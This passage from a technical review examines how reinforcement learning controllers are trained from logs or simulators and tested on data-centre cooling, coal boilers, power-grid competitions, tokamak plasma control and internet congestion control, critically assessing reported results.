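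The saving applies only to the air-cooling units. In Room A it was less than 1 kWh for every 100 kWh the servers used. Zhan and colleagues write that cooling takes 30–40% of the energy in a typical large data centre, so most of that energy must go to equipment the policy didn't control, such as chillers. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly, which could have shifted work to the chillers. In two before-and-after checks, the speed of the water pumps and the temperature of the incoming water hardly changed, which is reassuring, but the researchers didn't report the chillers' electricity use.

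The air in front of the servers stayed below its limit of 25 °C throughout, and Zhan and colleagues report no safety violations. They acknowledge that penalties in the reward may not ensure safety in unusual conditions. They also tested seven methods on a small rig with 22 servers and a stricter limit of 22 °C, running each for six hours at three levels of load. CQL, the conservative offline method, used little energy but let the air exceed the limit, while the new method stayed within it.

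Logs worked here but failed for BCOOLER, even though both sets were narrow. Here, the PID controllers' targets seldom changed. One likely reason for the difference is the reward. Zhan and colleagues calculate its energy terms directly from fan speeds and valve openings, which shows exactly how much energy each setting uses. BCOOLER had to infer the effect of its settings from the plant's total energy use, which also varies with the weather and the load. Knowledge of the room's layout probably helped too. Policies on the small rig saved less energy without the symmetry rule.

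### Why some exploration is acceptable

BCOOLER explored in buildings where people were shopping and living. A utility would be unlikely to allow that on its pumps, partly because mistakes show up faster in a cooling plant. Cooling plants have sensors for the temperatures that matter, and most effects BCOOLER had to predict appeared within 15 minutes, whereas a pressure wave in a water main can pass between two readings. Most mistakes in a cooling plant can also be undone by returning to its old rules, and until then the likely harm is a warm room and some wasted electricity.

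Data centres have less room for error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) warns that learning by trial and error could take a long time and could overheat servers and shut them down. Its controller instead trained on models fitted to data from a test facility. Zhan and colleagues also did all their training off the live system.

Lazic and colleagues changed fan and valve settings at random for three hours on a working server floor. They could do this because past operation had shown which settings were safe, and because small steps gave the temperatures time to respond. For a new data centre, which has no such record, they suggest starting with a cautious range and widening it gradually.

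## Power stations and electricity grids

Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) used logs to train a policy for the boilers of coal-fired power stations, four years before Zhan and a different team ran their data-centre tests. The resulting system, described in *DeepThermal*, advises operators at four plants in China. Researchers who work on electricity grids have mostly trained their controllers in simulators instead.

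### The boiler and its logs

In a coal-fired unit, mills grind the coal to powder, and fans blow it into the furnace through 20 to 48 openings. Operators adjust the air valve at each opening so that one large fireball forms in the middle and the coal burns completely. The heat makes steam, which drives a turbine. The unit must also deliver the power the grid requires, keep the pressure in the furnace below the pressure outside, and limit its emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx).

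Most modern coal-fired units already reach a combustion efficiency of 90–94%, which leaves little room for improvement, but they burn so much coal that even small gains matter. Zhan and colleagues estimate that an increase of half a percentage point would save a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

A unit has 70 to 100 important controls and more than 700 sensors. The researchers merged similar ones, which left 30–50 actions and 100–170 readings. They used one or two years of records at intervals of 20–30 seconds, or 1–2 million rows, and left out older data because the equipment had changed since. The reward was

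r = 0.8 × efficiency + 0.2 × reduction in NOx

A separate cost covered breaches of the limits on load, pressure and temperature. The policy maximises

Q_r − λ (Q_c − l)

where Q_r is the expected total reward, Q_c the expected total cost and l the cost that engineers will accept. Training raises λ while the cost is above l and lowers it otherwise. This limits the average cost, so it could still permit a rare serious breach.

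### Learning inside an unreliable model

Nobody had an accurate simulator of these boilers, so the team fitted a neural network to the logs. The network has three linked parts that follow the physical process. The first predicts the state of the mills, the second uses that to predict the state of the furnace, and the third uses the furnace's predicted state to predict that of the steam.

The model's reported root-mean-square error (0.00065) is smaller than its mean absolute error (0.0016), which is impossible on the same data. The researchers probably forgot to take the square root. If so, the model's error was about 38% smaller than that of an ordinary network of the same type.

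The policy trains on a mixture of real records and the model's predictions. Two filters, which Zhan and colleagues call restrictive exploration, limit the damage from bad predictions:

1. The software adds small random changes to the model's inputs and measures how much its output varies. If the output varies too much, the prediction is thrown away.
2. A second network estimates how common the remaining combinations of readings and actions are in the logs. Common ones keep their predicted reward, and rare ones get a smaller one.

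The reduced reward is

predicted reward / (1 + κ × (threshold − density))

where the density measures how common the combination is and κ sets the strength of the penalty. With κ = 5 and a density 0.2 below the threshold, a reward of 0.9 shrinks to 0.45. Unlike MOPO, which penalises every prediction, this method lets the policy use predictions freely where the logs are dense.

The first filter can miss the fault that troubled the BCOOLER team, whose models left out the effects of the controls. If a model leaves out a valve's effect, small changes to the valve setting don't alter its predictions, so the predictions look reliable. The second filter helps only if the proposed valve setting is rare in the logs. Zhan and colleagues judged their model by its prediction error, a measure that didn't reveal the problem at BCOOLER's plants.

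The method scored highest on two of six standard simulated robot tasks and second on three others. The best filter thresholds depended on how good the learned model was, and the researchers could tune them in the robot simulator but not on a boiler.

### Field tests at the power stations

The researchers publish measurements from two of the four plants. Most tests lasted 60 to 90 minutes, with the unit's output held at a set level.

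| Plant | Output (megawatts) | Largest gain in efficiency (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nanning | 270 | 0.52 |
| Nanning | 290 | 0.31 |
| Nanning | 310 | 0.48 |
| Langfang | 200 | 0.65 |
| Langfang | 250 | 0.56 |
| Langfang | 300 | 0.51 |

In the 200-megawatt test, efficiency rose from 93.34% to 93.99%, and average NOx fell by about 8%, from 128 to 119 milligrams per cubic metre. At Nanning and in the 250-megawatt test, NOx stayed roughly level.

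Each gain is the difference between the start of a test and its best moment, which biases the result in the system's favour. If efficiency readings fluctuated at random with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, the highest of 60 independent readings would be about 0.35 points above average even if nothing had improved. Other measurements suggest a real effect. In the 200-megawatt test the exhaust gas cooled from 137 °C to 128 °C, so less heat was going up the chimney, and in the 300-megawatt test the unburnt carbon in the ash fell from 0.56% to 0.38%. But nobody ran a comparison in which operators spent the same hour tuning the boiler without advice, and a result from one hour is weak evidence of how the system would perform over a year of changing coal.

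The policy only recommended settings, and operators made the changes by hand. A screen in the control room showed each current setting above the recommended one, with colours to mark large differences. The tests therefore measured the policy and the operators together. Zhan and colleagues don't report how often operators ignored a recommendation. That figure would help show whether the policy could safely run alone. They planned to retrain the policy every few months as the equipment aged.

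### Known equations and rare blackouts

A boiler is hard to simulate because combustion depends on the chemistry of the coal and on conditions in places too hot for sensors. A transmission grid, which carries electricity at high voltage from power stations to towns, is much easier. Engineers know how its lines connect, and the flows obey well-established equations. If a line fails, a good approximation for the flow on any other line is

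new flow = old flow + L × flow on the failed line

Engineers calculate the constant L from the grid's layout and electrical properties. Suppose three identical lines each carry 70 megawatts from a power station to a city. If one fails, half of its power shifts to each of the other two (L = 0.5), so each then carries 70 + 0.5 × 70 = 105 megawatts. Engineers can work this out without a log of such a failure. This approximation ignores losses and changes in voltage, but full simulators include them.

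Blackouts are also rare in the logs, because grid operators normally follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to withstand the loss of any single component. A simulator can produce as many blackouts as training requires. In *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026), a simulated grid run without intervention failed in 612 of 764 separate weeks.

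DeepThermal's task was better suited to learning from logs, because the policy only had to improve on everyday operation, which makes up nearly all of the records. Human operators made many of the decisions, so the logs probably also contain more variety than those of a plant run by fixed rules.

### What an agent can do in Grid2Op

In 2019 RTE, the operator of France's transmission grid, launched a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN). *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) explains that the organisers had to build an interactive environment, like a video game, because a fixed dataset wasn't enough. Since 2020 the competitions have used Grid2Op, RTE's open-source simulator. Every five simulated minutes, a controller receives the state of the grid and chooses an action, and a power-flow program computes the result.

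van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, explain the main types of action:

- **Line switching** disconnects or reconnects a line.
- **Bus splitting** reconfigures a substation. Each substation has two busbars, which are conductors that its lines, generators and customers can connect to. With everything on one busbar, power can pass between any of them. Dividing them between two busbars forces some of it to take another route.
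- **Redispatch** raises the output of some generators and lowers that of others.

Later competitions added batteries and curtailment, which means reducing wind or solar output.

Switching off a line can relieve an overload because electricity spreads over all available routes, regardless of their limits. Suppose 100 megawatts flow to a town over a direct line with a limit of 60 and a detour with a limit of 110. If the detour has three times the reactance (opposition to alternating current), the direct line carries 75 megawatts, which overloads it, and the detour carries 25. Disconnecting the direct line sends all 100 megawatts over the detour, still below its limit. Switching costs almost nothing, but it leaves the town dependent on a single line.

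Redispatch costs money because generators must deviate from the cheapest plan. Reconfiguring substations is cheap but gives the agent a huge number of options. A substation with ten connections and two busbars has 2¹⁰ / 2 = 512 arrangements, since swapping the busbars changes nothing. One of the 2020 competitions had more than 70,000 possible switching actions.

The simulator also imposes practical limits. *RL2Grid* (2025), a set of test problems based on Grid2Op, reports that an agent must wait before reconnecting a line and that generators can change their output only at a limited rate. By default, an agent can change only one substation and one line per step.

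A simulated blackout usually begins with an overloaded line. In the 2026 competition, a line disconnected if it stayed overloaded for more than three steps, or immediately if its load exceeded twice its limit. Suppose the two remaining lines to the city each carry 105 megawatts and have a limit of 100. If the agent does nothing, one of them soon disconnects. The last line then carries all 210 megawatts, more than twice its limit, so it disconnects at once and the city loses power. The agent could prevent this by generating 15 megawatts more in the city and 15 less at the distant power station, which would reduce the flow on each line to 97.5.

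A Grid2Op run ends as soon as any customer or generator is cut off. This is stricter than reality, where losing one substation is a local outage. The simulation is easier in other ways, because Grid2Op automatically controls voltage and keeps generation equal to consumption. Agents therefore don't learn to prevent blackouts that start with voltage problems or with a mismatch between generation and consumption.

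### Learned proposals and simulated checks

The two competitions held in late 2020 attracted more than 300 participants. In one, an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines, and in the other, the share of renewable energy varied. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the scoring over 24 test weeks. An immediate blackout scored −100, lasting as long as a controller that did nothing scored 0, and finishing the week scored 80. Controllers could earn up to 20 more points by lowering running costs, but no team earned any.

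A team from the Chinese company Baidu won both. Its agent worked roughly as follows:

1. If no line is close to its limit, it leaves the grid alone or returns substations to their original layout.
2. Otherwise, a neural network ranks about 1,000 actions that the team selected in advance.
3. The agent simulates the highest-ranked actions.
4. It carries out the one with the lowest predicted risk from line loads.

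An evolutionary algorithm trained the network to maximise survival time. The agent scored 59.3 against the opponent, while the runner-up scored 46.9 and an expert system supplied by the organisers scored about 25. But in nine of the 24 weeks, no agent lasted to the end.

All top ten teams in both competitions checked actions by simulation before carrying them out. This check works better in a competition than it would on a real grid, because the same program tests the action and computes what happens next. The check can still miss line failures and forecast errors, but it never relies on an incorrect model of the grid.

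The scores of the runner-up, from Huawei, give a rough idea of how much learning added. A search through 200 actions scored 40–45, a network trained to imitate that search scored 40, and further training with RL raised the score to nearly 50. But with varying renewables, a team that simply simulated 200 chosen actions came second with 49.3, behind Baidu's 51.1.

Teams without learned policies continued to do well, as the results that van der Sar and colleagues collected show.

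| Competition | Winner | High-placed entries without a learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020, line attacks | Evolved policy with simulation | Fifth |
| Late 2020, renewables | The same team and method | Second |
| 2021 | Policy network, expert rules and simulation | Second, apart from its alarms |
| 2022 | AlphaZero-style search with a redispatch optimiser | Second and third |
| 2023 | Trained switching agent with a redispatch optimiser | – |

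AlphaZero is a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. A version for electricity grids searches through sequences of switching actions.

### A competitive controller without a learned policy

Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered the 2026 competition with a controller that collects promising actions from a library, power-flow formulas and optimisers, simulates each one ten minutes ahead, and picks the best. It has no learned decision rule. On a grid with 118 substations and 186 lines, it finished 189 of the 208 test weeks and ranked among the top five entries.

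The researchers also ran parts of the controller separately on their 764 practice weeks.

| Controller | Weeks finished |
|---|---|
| Complete controller | 706 |
| Without deliberately disconnected lines | 679 |
| Without the OptimCVXPY optimiser | 631 |
| Doing nothing | 152 |
| OptimCVXPY alone | 70 |

OptimCVXPY adjusts generators, batteries and renewables using simplified power-flow equations. On its own, it did worse than doing nothing, mostly because it ended up needing generator changes that were physically impossible. It became useful once the controller checked its proposals in the full simulator.

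The second row of the table reflects a loophole in the rules. The opponent cancelled an attack if a line it could target in that region was already out of service. By keeping one such line disconnected in each region, the controller cut the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62. On a real grid, disconnecting lines would not prevent storm damage to others and would leave less backup. But the controller finished 89% of the weeks without this trick, so most of its success did not depend on the loophole.

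Krame Kadurha and colleagues tried machine learning. A network that proposed extra actions made no measurable difference, and one that ranked actions only matched the hand-written formula. A policy that chose actions directly did worse after training than before. The researchers caution that these results apply to the models they tested, not to learning in general.

The controller had five minutes for each decision and made 99% of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds, so a learned policy's speed would bring little benefit here.

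### From competitions to control rooms

Grid control room staff still switch lines and adjust power output by hand (Viebahn et al., 2022). No grid operator seems to have reported letting a learned agent do this on a live transmission grid without human approval.

AI4REALNET may be the largest European effort to bring such agents into control rooms. The €4 million project runs from October 2023 to March 2027 and also covers railways and air traffic. Its partners include RTE and TenneT, which operates the Dutch transmission grid. The project studies full human control, joint learning by people and AI, and fully automatic control, according to *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report on CORDIS, the European Commission's research website. The report covers work up to September 2025 and describes tests in simulated environments. According to the report, an agent trained by imitation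 outperformed the deep RL agents used for comparison.

The project's grid software, AINETUS, is now open source. LF Energy's *AINETUS* lists it at the "sandbox" stage and says it is meant to support operators' judgement, not replace it. One of its two grid applications concerns the move from simulation to real operation. According to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, the assistant has to cope with real conditions and alert the operator when gaps in the data rule out full autonomy. In the presentation *AINETUS*, project coordinator Bessa (2026) states that "humans remain accountable" and gives April 2026 as the planned date for combining the components on a virtual machine at RTE, a software test that doesn't involve controlling the French grid.

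Overloads leave minutes to respond, so a person has time to approve an agent's action. Emergencies that threaten the stability of the whole grid often require action within tens of milliseconds, according to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024), so an agent handling them would have to act without approval. *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports numerical tests of five such agents, using operating data from the East China Grid. Each decision took less than 20 milliseconds. Three of the agents corrected the grid's frequency in every test case, but they left lines overloaded in 68, 86 and 16 cases.

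## Plasma control in fusion experiments

Fusion researchers need controllers that act even faster, in some cases 10,000 times a second. Their machines, called tokamaks, are research devices that don't supply power to customers, so a failure doesn't cause an outage. They are relevant to this report because researchers have tested both alternatives to learning on a live system. Some trained controllers in physics simulators, others used records of past experiments, and both groups then ran their controllers on a real tokamak.

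### The machine and its failures

A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields confine a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have come loose from its atoms. Researchers use it to make atomic nuclei fuse and release energy. A strong electric current flows through the plasma, and coils around the chamber adjust the magnetic field to keep the plasma in shape and away from the walls. Each experiment, or shot, lasts one or two seconds on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne, Switzerland. The records of DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego, contain about four seconds per shot.

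A vertically stretched plasma keeps its heat better than a round one, but it is unstable. Any slight drift up or down grows exponentially, and without correction the plasma can hit the wall within milliseconds. This is a common cause of disruptions, in which the plasma collapses and can put severe loads on the machine's structure. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, report that 95 of 251 shots on that Chinese machine disrupted, about three-quarters of them after a loss of vertical control. Other machines have lower disruption rates. At JET, a large tokamak in England, improved operation cut the rate from about 15% to below 4%.

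A controller that started from nothing would lose the plasma almost at once, so learning on the live machine would take many shots. At 10,000 decisions a second, a million decisions take only 100 seconds of plasma, but if each attempt lasted 5 milliseconds, the controller would make 50 decisions per shot and need 20,000 shots to reach a million. Many of those shots could strain the machine. By comparison, one of the largest sets of DIII-D records that researchers have used for RL has about 18,000 shots from more than a decade. Machine time is also expensive, and one team tested its controller at the end of shots to avoid disturbing other researchers' experiments.

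### Training in a physics simulator

Degrave, Felici and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained controllers for the TCV tokamak entirely in a simulator (*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, 2022). Tokamak controllers usually combine precomputed coil currents, several feedback loops and a program that reconstructs the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements, and engineers have to rework much of this for each new shape. The team replaced this design with one neural network that turns 92 sensor readings and a list of targets into voltages for 19 coils.

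The simulator rests on well-established physics. On the timescales that matter here, the magnetic force on the plasma balances its pressure:

J × B = ∇p

J is the electric current density, B is the magnetic field, and ∇p describes how the pressure changes from place to place. Circuit equations give the currents in the coils and the chamber's metal. The simulator has adjustable parameters for the pressure, the current distribution and the plasma's electrical resistance instead of calculating how heat moves through the plasma.

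The reward has to combine several targets, such as the total current, the plasma's boundary and the position of the X-point, where the boundary crosses itself. The software first converts each error into a quality between 0 and 1. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, give a conversion that amounts to

quality = 2 / (1 + 19^x), where x = (error − good) / (bad − good)

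An error at or below "good" gives the maximum quality of 1, and an error equal to "bad" gives 0.1. The table compares the 2022 setting with a narrower one that Tracey and colleagues tried later.

| Boundary error (cm) | Quality, good = 0.5 and bad = 5 | Quality, good = 0 and bad = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

One way to combine the qualities q into a single reward is a weighted average that favours the worst of them:

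reward = Σ w q e^(αq) / Σ w e^(αq)

With equal weights w and α = −5, qualities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give a reward of 0.35, whereas their plain average is 0.7. A policy therefore can't make up for a badly placed X-point by controlling the current perfectly.

### Varying the simulator and avoiding its weak spots

The simulator's adjustable parameters differ from shot to shot on the real machine, and no sensor measures them directly. Degrave and colleagues therefore drew new values at random for each simulated shot and kept them fixed until it ended. The policy didn't receive these values, so it had to find voltages that worked for all of them. This technique is known as domain randomisation. If ξ stands for one set of values, training looks for the policy π that maximises

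average over ξ of J(π, ξ)

where J is the expected discounted reward. The team also added sensor noise, delays and random offsets in the power supplies.

The ranges for the random values came from past experiments, so this approach also requires logs, but only to set a few numbers. A controller can perform well on average and still perform poorly in a small part of the range.

Randomising the simulator's parameters doesn't help where its equations are wrong. Where Degrave and colleagues knew the simulator was unreliable, they lowered the reward or ended the simulated shot with a large penalty, so the policy learned to avoid those regions. For example, TCV's power supplies can get stuck at zero current if the controller requests too little voltage when reversing a coil's current. The researchers penalised currents near zero, and the policy learned to apply more voltage when it reversed a current.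 They taught the policy the machine's operating limits in a similar way.

The policies then ran on TCV without further training. The table gives typical (root-mean-square) errors.

| Plasma | Current error (kA) | Boundary error (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic sequence of shapes | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Strongly stretched | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Shape planned for ITER, with extra heating | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Reversed D shape | 3.5 | 1.3 |
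| "Snowflake" with two X-points | 0.50 | 0.65 |

ITER is a much larger tokamak under construction in France. All the errors are within 5 kA and 2 cm, limits that Degrave and colleagues consider a reasonable aim. The reconstruction they used to measure the boundary is accurate to only about 1 cm, so small differences between rows mean little.

The strongly stretched plasma left the least time for correction. Its vertical drift grew at a rate of about 1,400 per second, or 15% between decisions. Without correction, a drift of 1 millimetre would reach about 67 millimetres in 3 milliseconds.

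The team also kept two separate plasmas in the chamber at once for 200 milliseconds. Degrave and colleagues think conventional methods could probably do this too, but with much more design work, and they argue for RL mainly because it saves this work. They measured accuracy against set targets and did not compare it with that of a conventional controller making the same shapes. They warn that their policies might still cause disruptions, so a machine that can't tolerate disruptions needs a fallback controller or an automatic shutdown.

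### Better in simulation, worse on the machine

The 2022 reward does not increase when a policy reduces its boundary error below half a centimetre. Tracey and colleagues, many of whom had worked on the 2022 study, tried the narrower setting on a task where the plasma only had to keep its shape. They then ran each policy on TCV for one plasma discharge.

| Policy | Simulated boundary error (cm) | Error on TCV (cm) |
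|---|---|---|
| Older policy | 0.69 | 1.21 |
| Retrained with improved software | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Retrained with the narrower reward as well | 0.18 | 0.86 |

The narrower reward halved the error in simulation but increased it on the real machine. Each policy was tested in one shot, so the increase could be due to chance. Tracey and colleagues suspect that the plasma's resistance was near the edge of the range used in training and that the more precise policy performed worse under those conditions. They conclude that further gains in simulation would help little on this task until the simulator matches the machine better.

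The snowflake needed a different training schedule. When training used the narrower reward from the start, policies often failed to form the shape, because a misplaced X-point received almost no reward and the policy had little indication of how to improve. Training with the wider reward first and the narrower one afterwards cut the simulated X-point error from 0.67 to 0.29 cm. On TCV, a policy trained for X-point accuracy had an error of 1.74 cm, about half the 3.66 cm of an earlier shot. But the plasma began to oscillate vertically and disrupted 0.58 seconds after the policy took over, and the 1.74 cm figure covers only the time before that.

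Persistent offsets were another problem. The 2022 policies had no memory, so they couldn't add up a small error that lasted and gradually correct for it, as a PID controller does. Tracey and colleagues gave the policy an extra input, the average current error so far:

average error = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_t) / t

In simulation, this removed much of the offset in the plasma current but made errors in shape slightly larger. Xing and colleagues tried a similar remedy for vertical position on EXL-50U. In their simulator, adding the accumulated error cut a time-weighted measure of tracking error by almost 80%, to less than half that of the PID controller. In seven live shots, their RL controller used less coil voltage than the PID controller, with about the same average error, typically 1–5 millimetres.

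### A controller outside its trained range

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) brought RL-based magnetic control to DIII-D. The standard shape controller there reconstructs the plasma's boundary in real time and then corrects errors in its shape. Like the TCV policies, their policy skips the reconstruction and turns raw magnetic signals into coil commands 4,000 times a second. During training, a second network received the exact simulated shape and estimated action values. The policy never received that information, and it was the only network that ran on the machine.

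The early controllers, labelled RL24, were trained on simulated plasmas that started at various temperatures. The simulation included no extra heating, so the plasmas cooled and most of the training was at low pressure. On DIII-D, the controllers' errors in shape and position stayed below 2 cm at low pressure but grew as heating raised the pressure. In one strongly heated shot, the controller kept the centre of the plasma in place, but the outer boundary moved much closer to the wall. In another, the errors disappeared once the heating stopped.

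To train the next controllers, RL25, the team scaled measured temperature and density profiles by a random factor of up to 4 for each simulated shot. The pressure stayed constant during each shot but varied between shots, so the policy was trained on both high and low pressures. On DIII-D, these controllers kept the boundary within 1.5 cm of its target and the centre within 1 cm, and their errors no longer grew with pressure.

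This is good evidence that the training conditions caused the earlier errors, but the comparison isn't clean because the new controllers also used a different reference shot and more starting conditions. The height of the X-point was still off by about 4 cm. Subbotin and colleagues attribute this to the current near the plasma's edge, which their training procedure didn't control.

They suggest that a future fusion power plant could treat the range of plasma conditions used in training as its limit for normal operation. If the plasma left that range, the plant would switch to machine protection instead of relying on the policy.

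### Learning rotation from 18,000 shots

Plasma also rotates around the ring, at speeds that differ from the core to the edge. This rotation profile affects the plasma's stability, but it is hard to control because many interacting processes influence it and a change in one place spreads to others. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026) had no simulator accurate enough for the task, so they trained a policy using only past records from DIII-D. These records cover about 18,000 shots and about 20 hours of plasma in total. Every 20 milliseconds, the policy sets the power and torque of beams of fast particles, the flow of gas into the chamber and the power of microwave heating.

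The researchers fitted 25 neural networks to the records, each on a different random resampling of the shots. Each network predicts the most likely next state and a spread around it that represents randomness in the plasma.

For each simulated shot, the software picks one of the 25 models and uses it until the shot ends. Training therefore maximises

(1/25) × Σ J(π, model i)

This is domain randomisation that varies learned models instead of physical parameters. It assumes that the real tokamak's behaviour falls within the range of the 25 models. MOPO penalises uncertain predictions, but Sonker and colleagues instead expect the policy to avoid relying on them because the models' predictions vary more widely where they are uncertain.

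The policy trains with PPO, which needs fresh data from the current version of the policy. Logs can't provide that, but learned models can. After each batch of simulated shots, PPO compares the new policy with the old one:

ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

and maximises the average of

min [ ρ A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ]

A is the advantage, which measures how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual result in that state. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, if the old policy chose a good action 10% of the time, raising that above 12% doesn't increase the objective further. This limits each update, but after thousands of updates the policy can still end up far from anything the operators did in the logs, in conditions where the models' predictions are unreliable.

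### Scores from the models used for training

Sonker and colleagues compared the methods in the 25 models because live tests were too expensive. They tested three similar shots from one session, with ten random repeats of each. The table shows their results beside those of *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion*, a 2026 benchmark from a partly overlapping team, which used 300 shots. Only the rankings are comparable between the two studies, not the sizes of the errors.

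| Method | Rotation error, Sonker and colleagues | Rotation error, benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 29.50 | 9.36 |
| EDAC | 32.07 | 13.30 |
| MOBILE | 32.99 | 26.86 |
| Imitation | 36.48 | 17.76 |
| RAMBO | 40.05 | 8.03 |
| CQL | 80.79 | 13.58 |
| MOPO | 84.63 | 8.66 |

EDAC learns directly from the logs and uses the lowest of several estimates of each action's value. MOPO, MOBILE and RAMBO train with learned models, and each guards against the models' errors in a different way.

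Sonker and colleagues' test favours PPO because PPO trained in the same 25 models used to score it. The test averages the models' predictions at each step instead of picking one model per shot, but averaging doesn't remove an error they all share. If every model overestimates how much gas slows the plasma, PPO will learn to rely on gas and score well for it. Imitation, EDAC and CQL trained on the records, so they could not adapt to the models' errors.

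The bias could easily account for PPO's lead of 2.6 over EDAC. But MOPO also trained in these models and came second to last of 13 methods, so access to them isn't enough for a good score. Sonker and colleagues blame penalties like MOPO's for making policies too cautious. CQL, which lowers the estimated values of actions missing from the logs, did much worse than plain imitation.

The benchmark shows that such models predict some aspects of the real machine poorly. In real shots outside its training data, the benchmark's ensemble, reportedly the one behind the DIII-D policy, explains 89% of the variance in the main number that summarises pressure, but only 30–45% in the four numbers that summarise rotation.

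The benchmark also separates training from testing. The ensemble first generates artificial shots, and any method that needs a model must fit its own model to those shots. The original ensemble then scores the policies. PPO still beat imitation, EDAC and CQL on rotation, which suggests its earlier result wasn't only due to the shared models.

But the artificial shots are much easier to model than real ones. The newly fitted models explain 81–91% of the variance in the artificial shots' rotation. This helps methods that train in learned models, and four such methods took the top four places. MOPO rose to third, while MOBILE dropped from third to last of 12. No method was best for all four profiles in the benchmark. COMBO, which combines a learned model with CQL's conservative value estimates, did best on density, and MOPO did best on temperature and pressure.

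### One live shot

Sonker and colleagues tested the PPO policy in one shot on DIII-D. The policy took over after 1.5 seconds and adjusted the beams' torque to bring the rotation towards its target. When the target dropped at 3 seconds, the policy sharply increased the gas flow and slightly reduced the torque, and the rotation fell. The researchers say the gas alone can't explain such a large drop in rotation. They suspect that a temporary effect slowed the plasma and that the rotation then stayed at the lower level.

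At 4.5 seconds the target changed again, to one that nearly matched the existing profile. The rotation near the core jumped anyway, then moved back towards the target at about 5.2 seconds, though the policy did not contribute to this return. Sonker and colleagues looked for known instabilities and found no clear cause. The rotation also stayed offset from its target during the shot. A second shot with fixed settings would have helped show how much of the drop at 3 seconds the policy caused.

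When the researchers repeated the experiment in their models, the policy tracked its targets much better. They attributed the difference mainly to the sensor data. The models had trained on smooth profiles that software fits to the measurements after a shot, while the live policy received noisier real-time estimates. A model the team had tried to fit to the real-time estimates learned poorly. Adding random noise to the policy's inputs during training didn't eliminate the difference. A water utility could have the same problem if it cleaned its historian's data for training and then gave the policy raw SCADA readings.

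The learned models also did not include delays in the equipment's response. The microwave and beam systems had faults during the test session. Upgrades over the decade had changed how DIII-D responds, so the older records describe a somewhat different machine.

### How well the physics is known

Nobody has tried both approaches on the same plasma-control task, so these results show what makes each one feasible but not which gives better control. Researchers have used both at DIII-D, and the choice depended on what they could simulate reliably. They have reliable equations for the magnetic field, with a few unknown parameters that they can vary in training. They lack an equally reliable simulator for rotation, so they had to learn its behaviour from records. Water systems are similar in that EPANET simulates flow in pipes, but there is no comparable simulator for the coagulant at Drayton Valley.

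Even good records would not have been enough to train a controller for some of the plasma shapes on TCV. Degrave and colleagues point out that past shots contain little or no data on shapes nobody has made before, whereas a simulator can calculate them.

Known physics helps only if the simulator includes it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U*, trained a policy on a simple linear model that treats the plasma as a rigid body. A million training steps took 30–40 minutes on one graphics card, and the policy controlled a live plasma for 650 milliseconds. Compared with a similar shot under PID control, the average error in horizontal position fell from 16 to 5 millimetres, though the plasma current varied more. The policy couldn't fully sustain plasmas with an X-point, because the model leaves out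 changes in shape. Other teams used more detailed simulators that include this physics but need much more computing power.

When researchers know only part of the physics, they can combine physical equations with past data. Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* to plan how to shut a plasma down safely.

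## Congestion control and video delivery on the internet

Most teams that have put learned controllers on real internet traffic trained them in simulators or on logs, and used the traffic only for testing. They did this even though the main objections to learning on a live system, harm and slow data, are not much of an obstacle on the internet. A bad decision by a video server usually just blurs or freezes a viewer's picture for a moment, and a large service handles millions of sessions, so data comes in quickly.

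### How a sender chooses its rate

A computer sends data over the internet in packets, and the receiver acknowledges each one that arrives. The sender does not know how much data the route can carry or who else is using it, so it uses congestion control, which sets the sending rate based on how late the acknowledgements are and how many are missing.

Suppose a link carries 1,000 packets a second and its queue has room for 100. A sender that transmits 1,200 a second fills the queue in half a second. Each new packet then waits a tenth of a second, and the link discards 200 packets every second.

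Packets may be lost without congestion, for example when a phone moves from one mast to another. CUBIC, the default method in Linux, slows down after any loss, so it leaves much of the capacity unused on links with random loss. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control* (Jay, Rotman and colleagues, 2018) describes a learned controller, Aurora, that can tell the two kinds of loss apart because only loss from congestion rises with the sending rate.

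For each short interval, Aurora receives three numbers: how fast the delay is changing, the delay relative to the lowest seen so far, and the packets sent relative to those acknowledged. It then raises or lowers its rate. The reward is

10 × throughput − 1,000 × delay − 2,000 × loss

with throughput in packets per second, delay in seconds and loss as a fraction. One more percentage point of loss costs 20, which two extra packets a second make up for, so Aurora has little reason to slow down for random loss.

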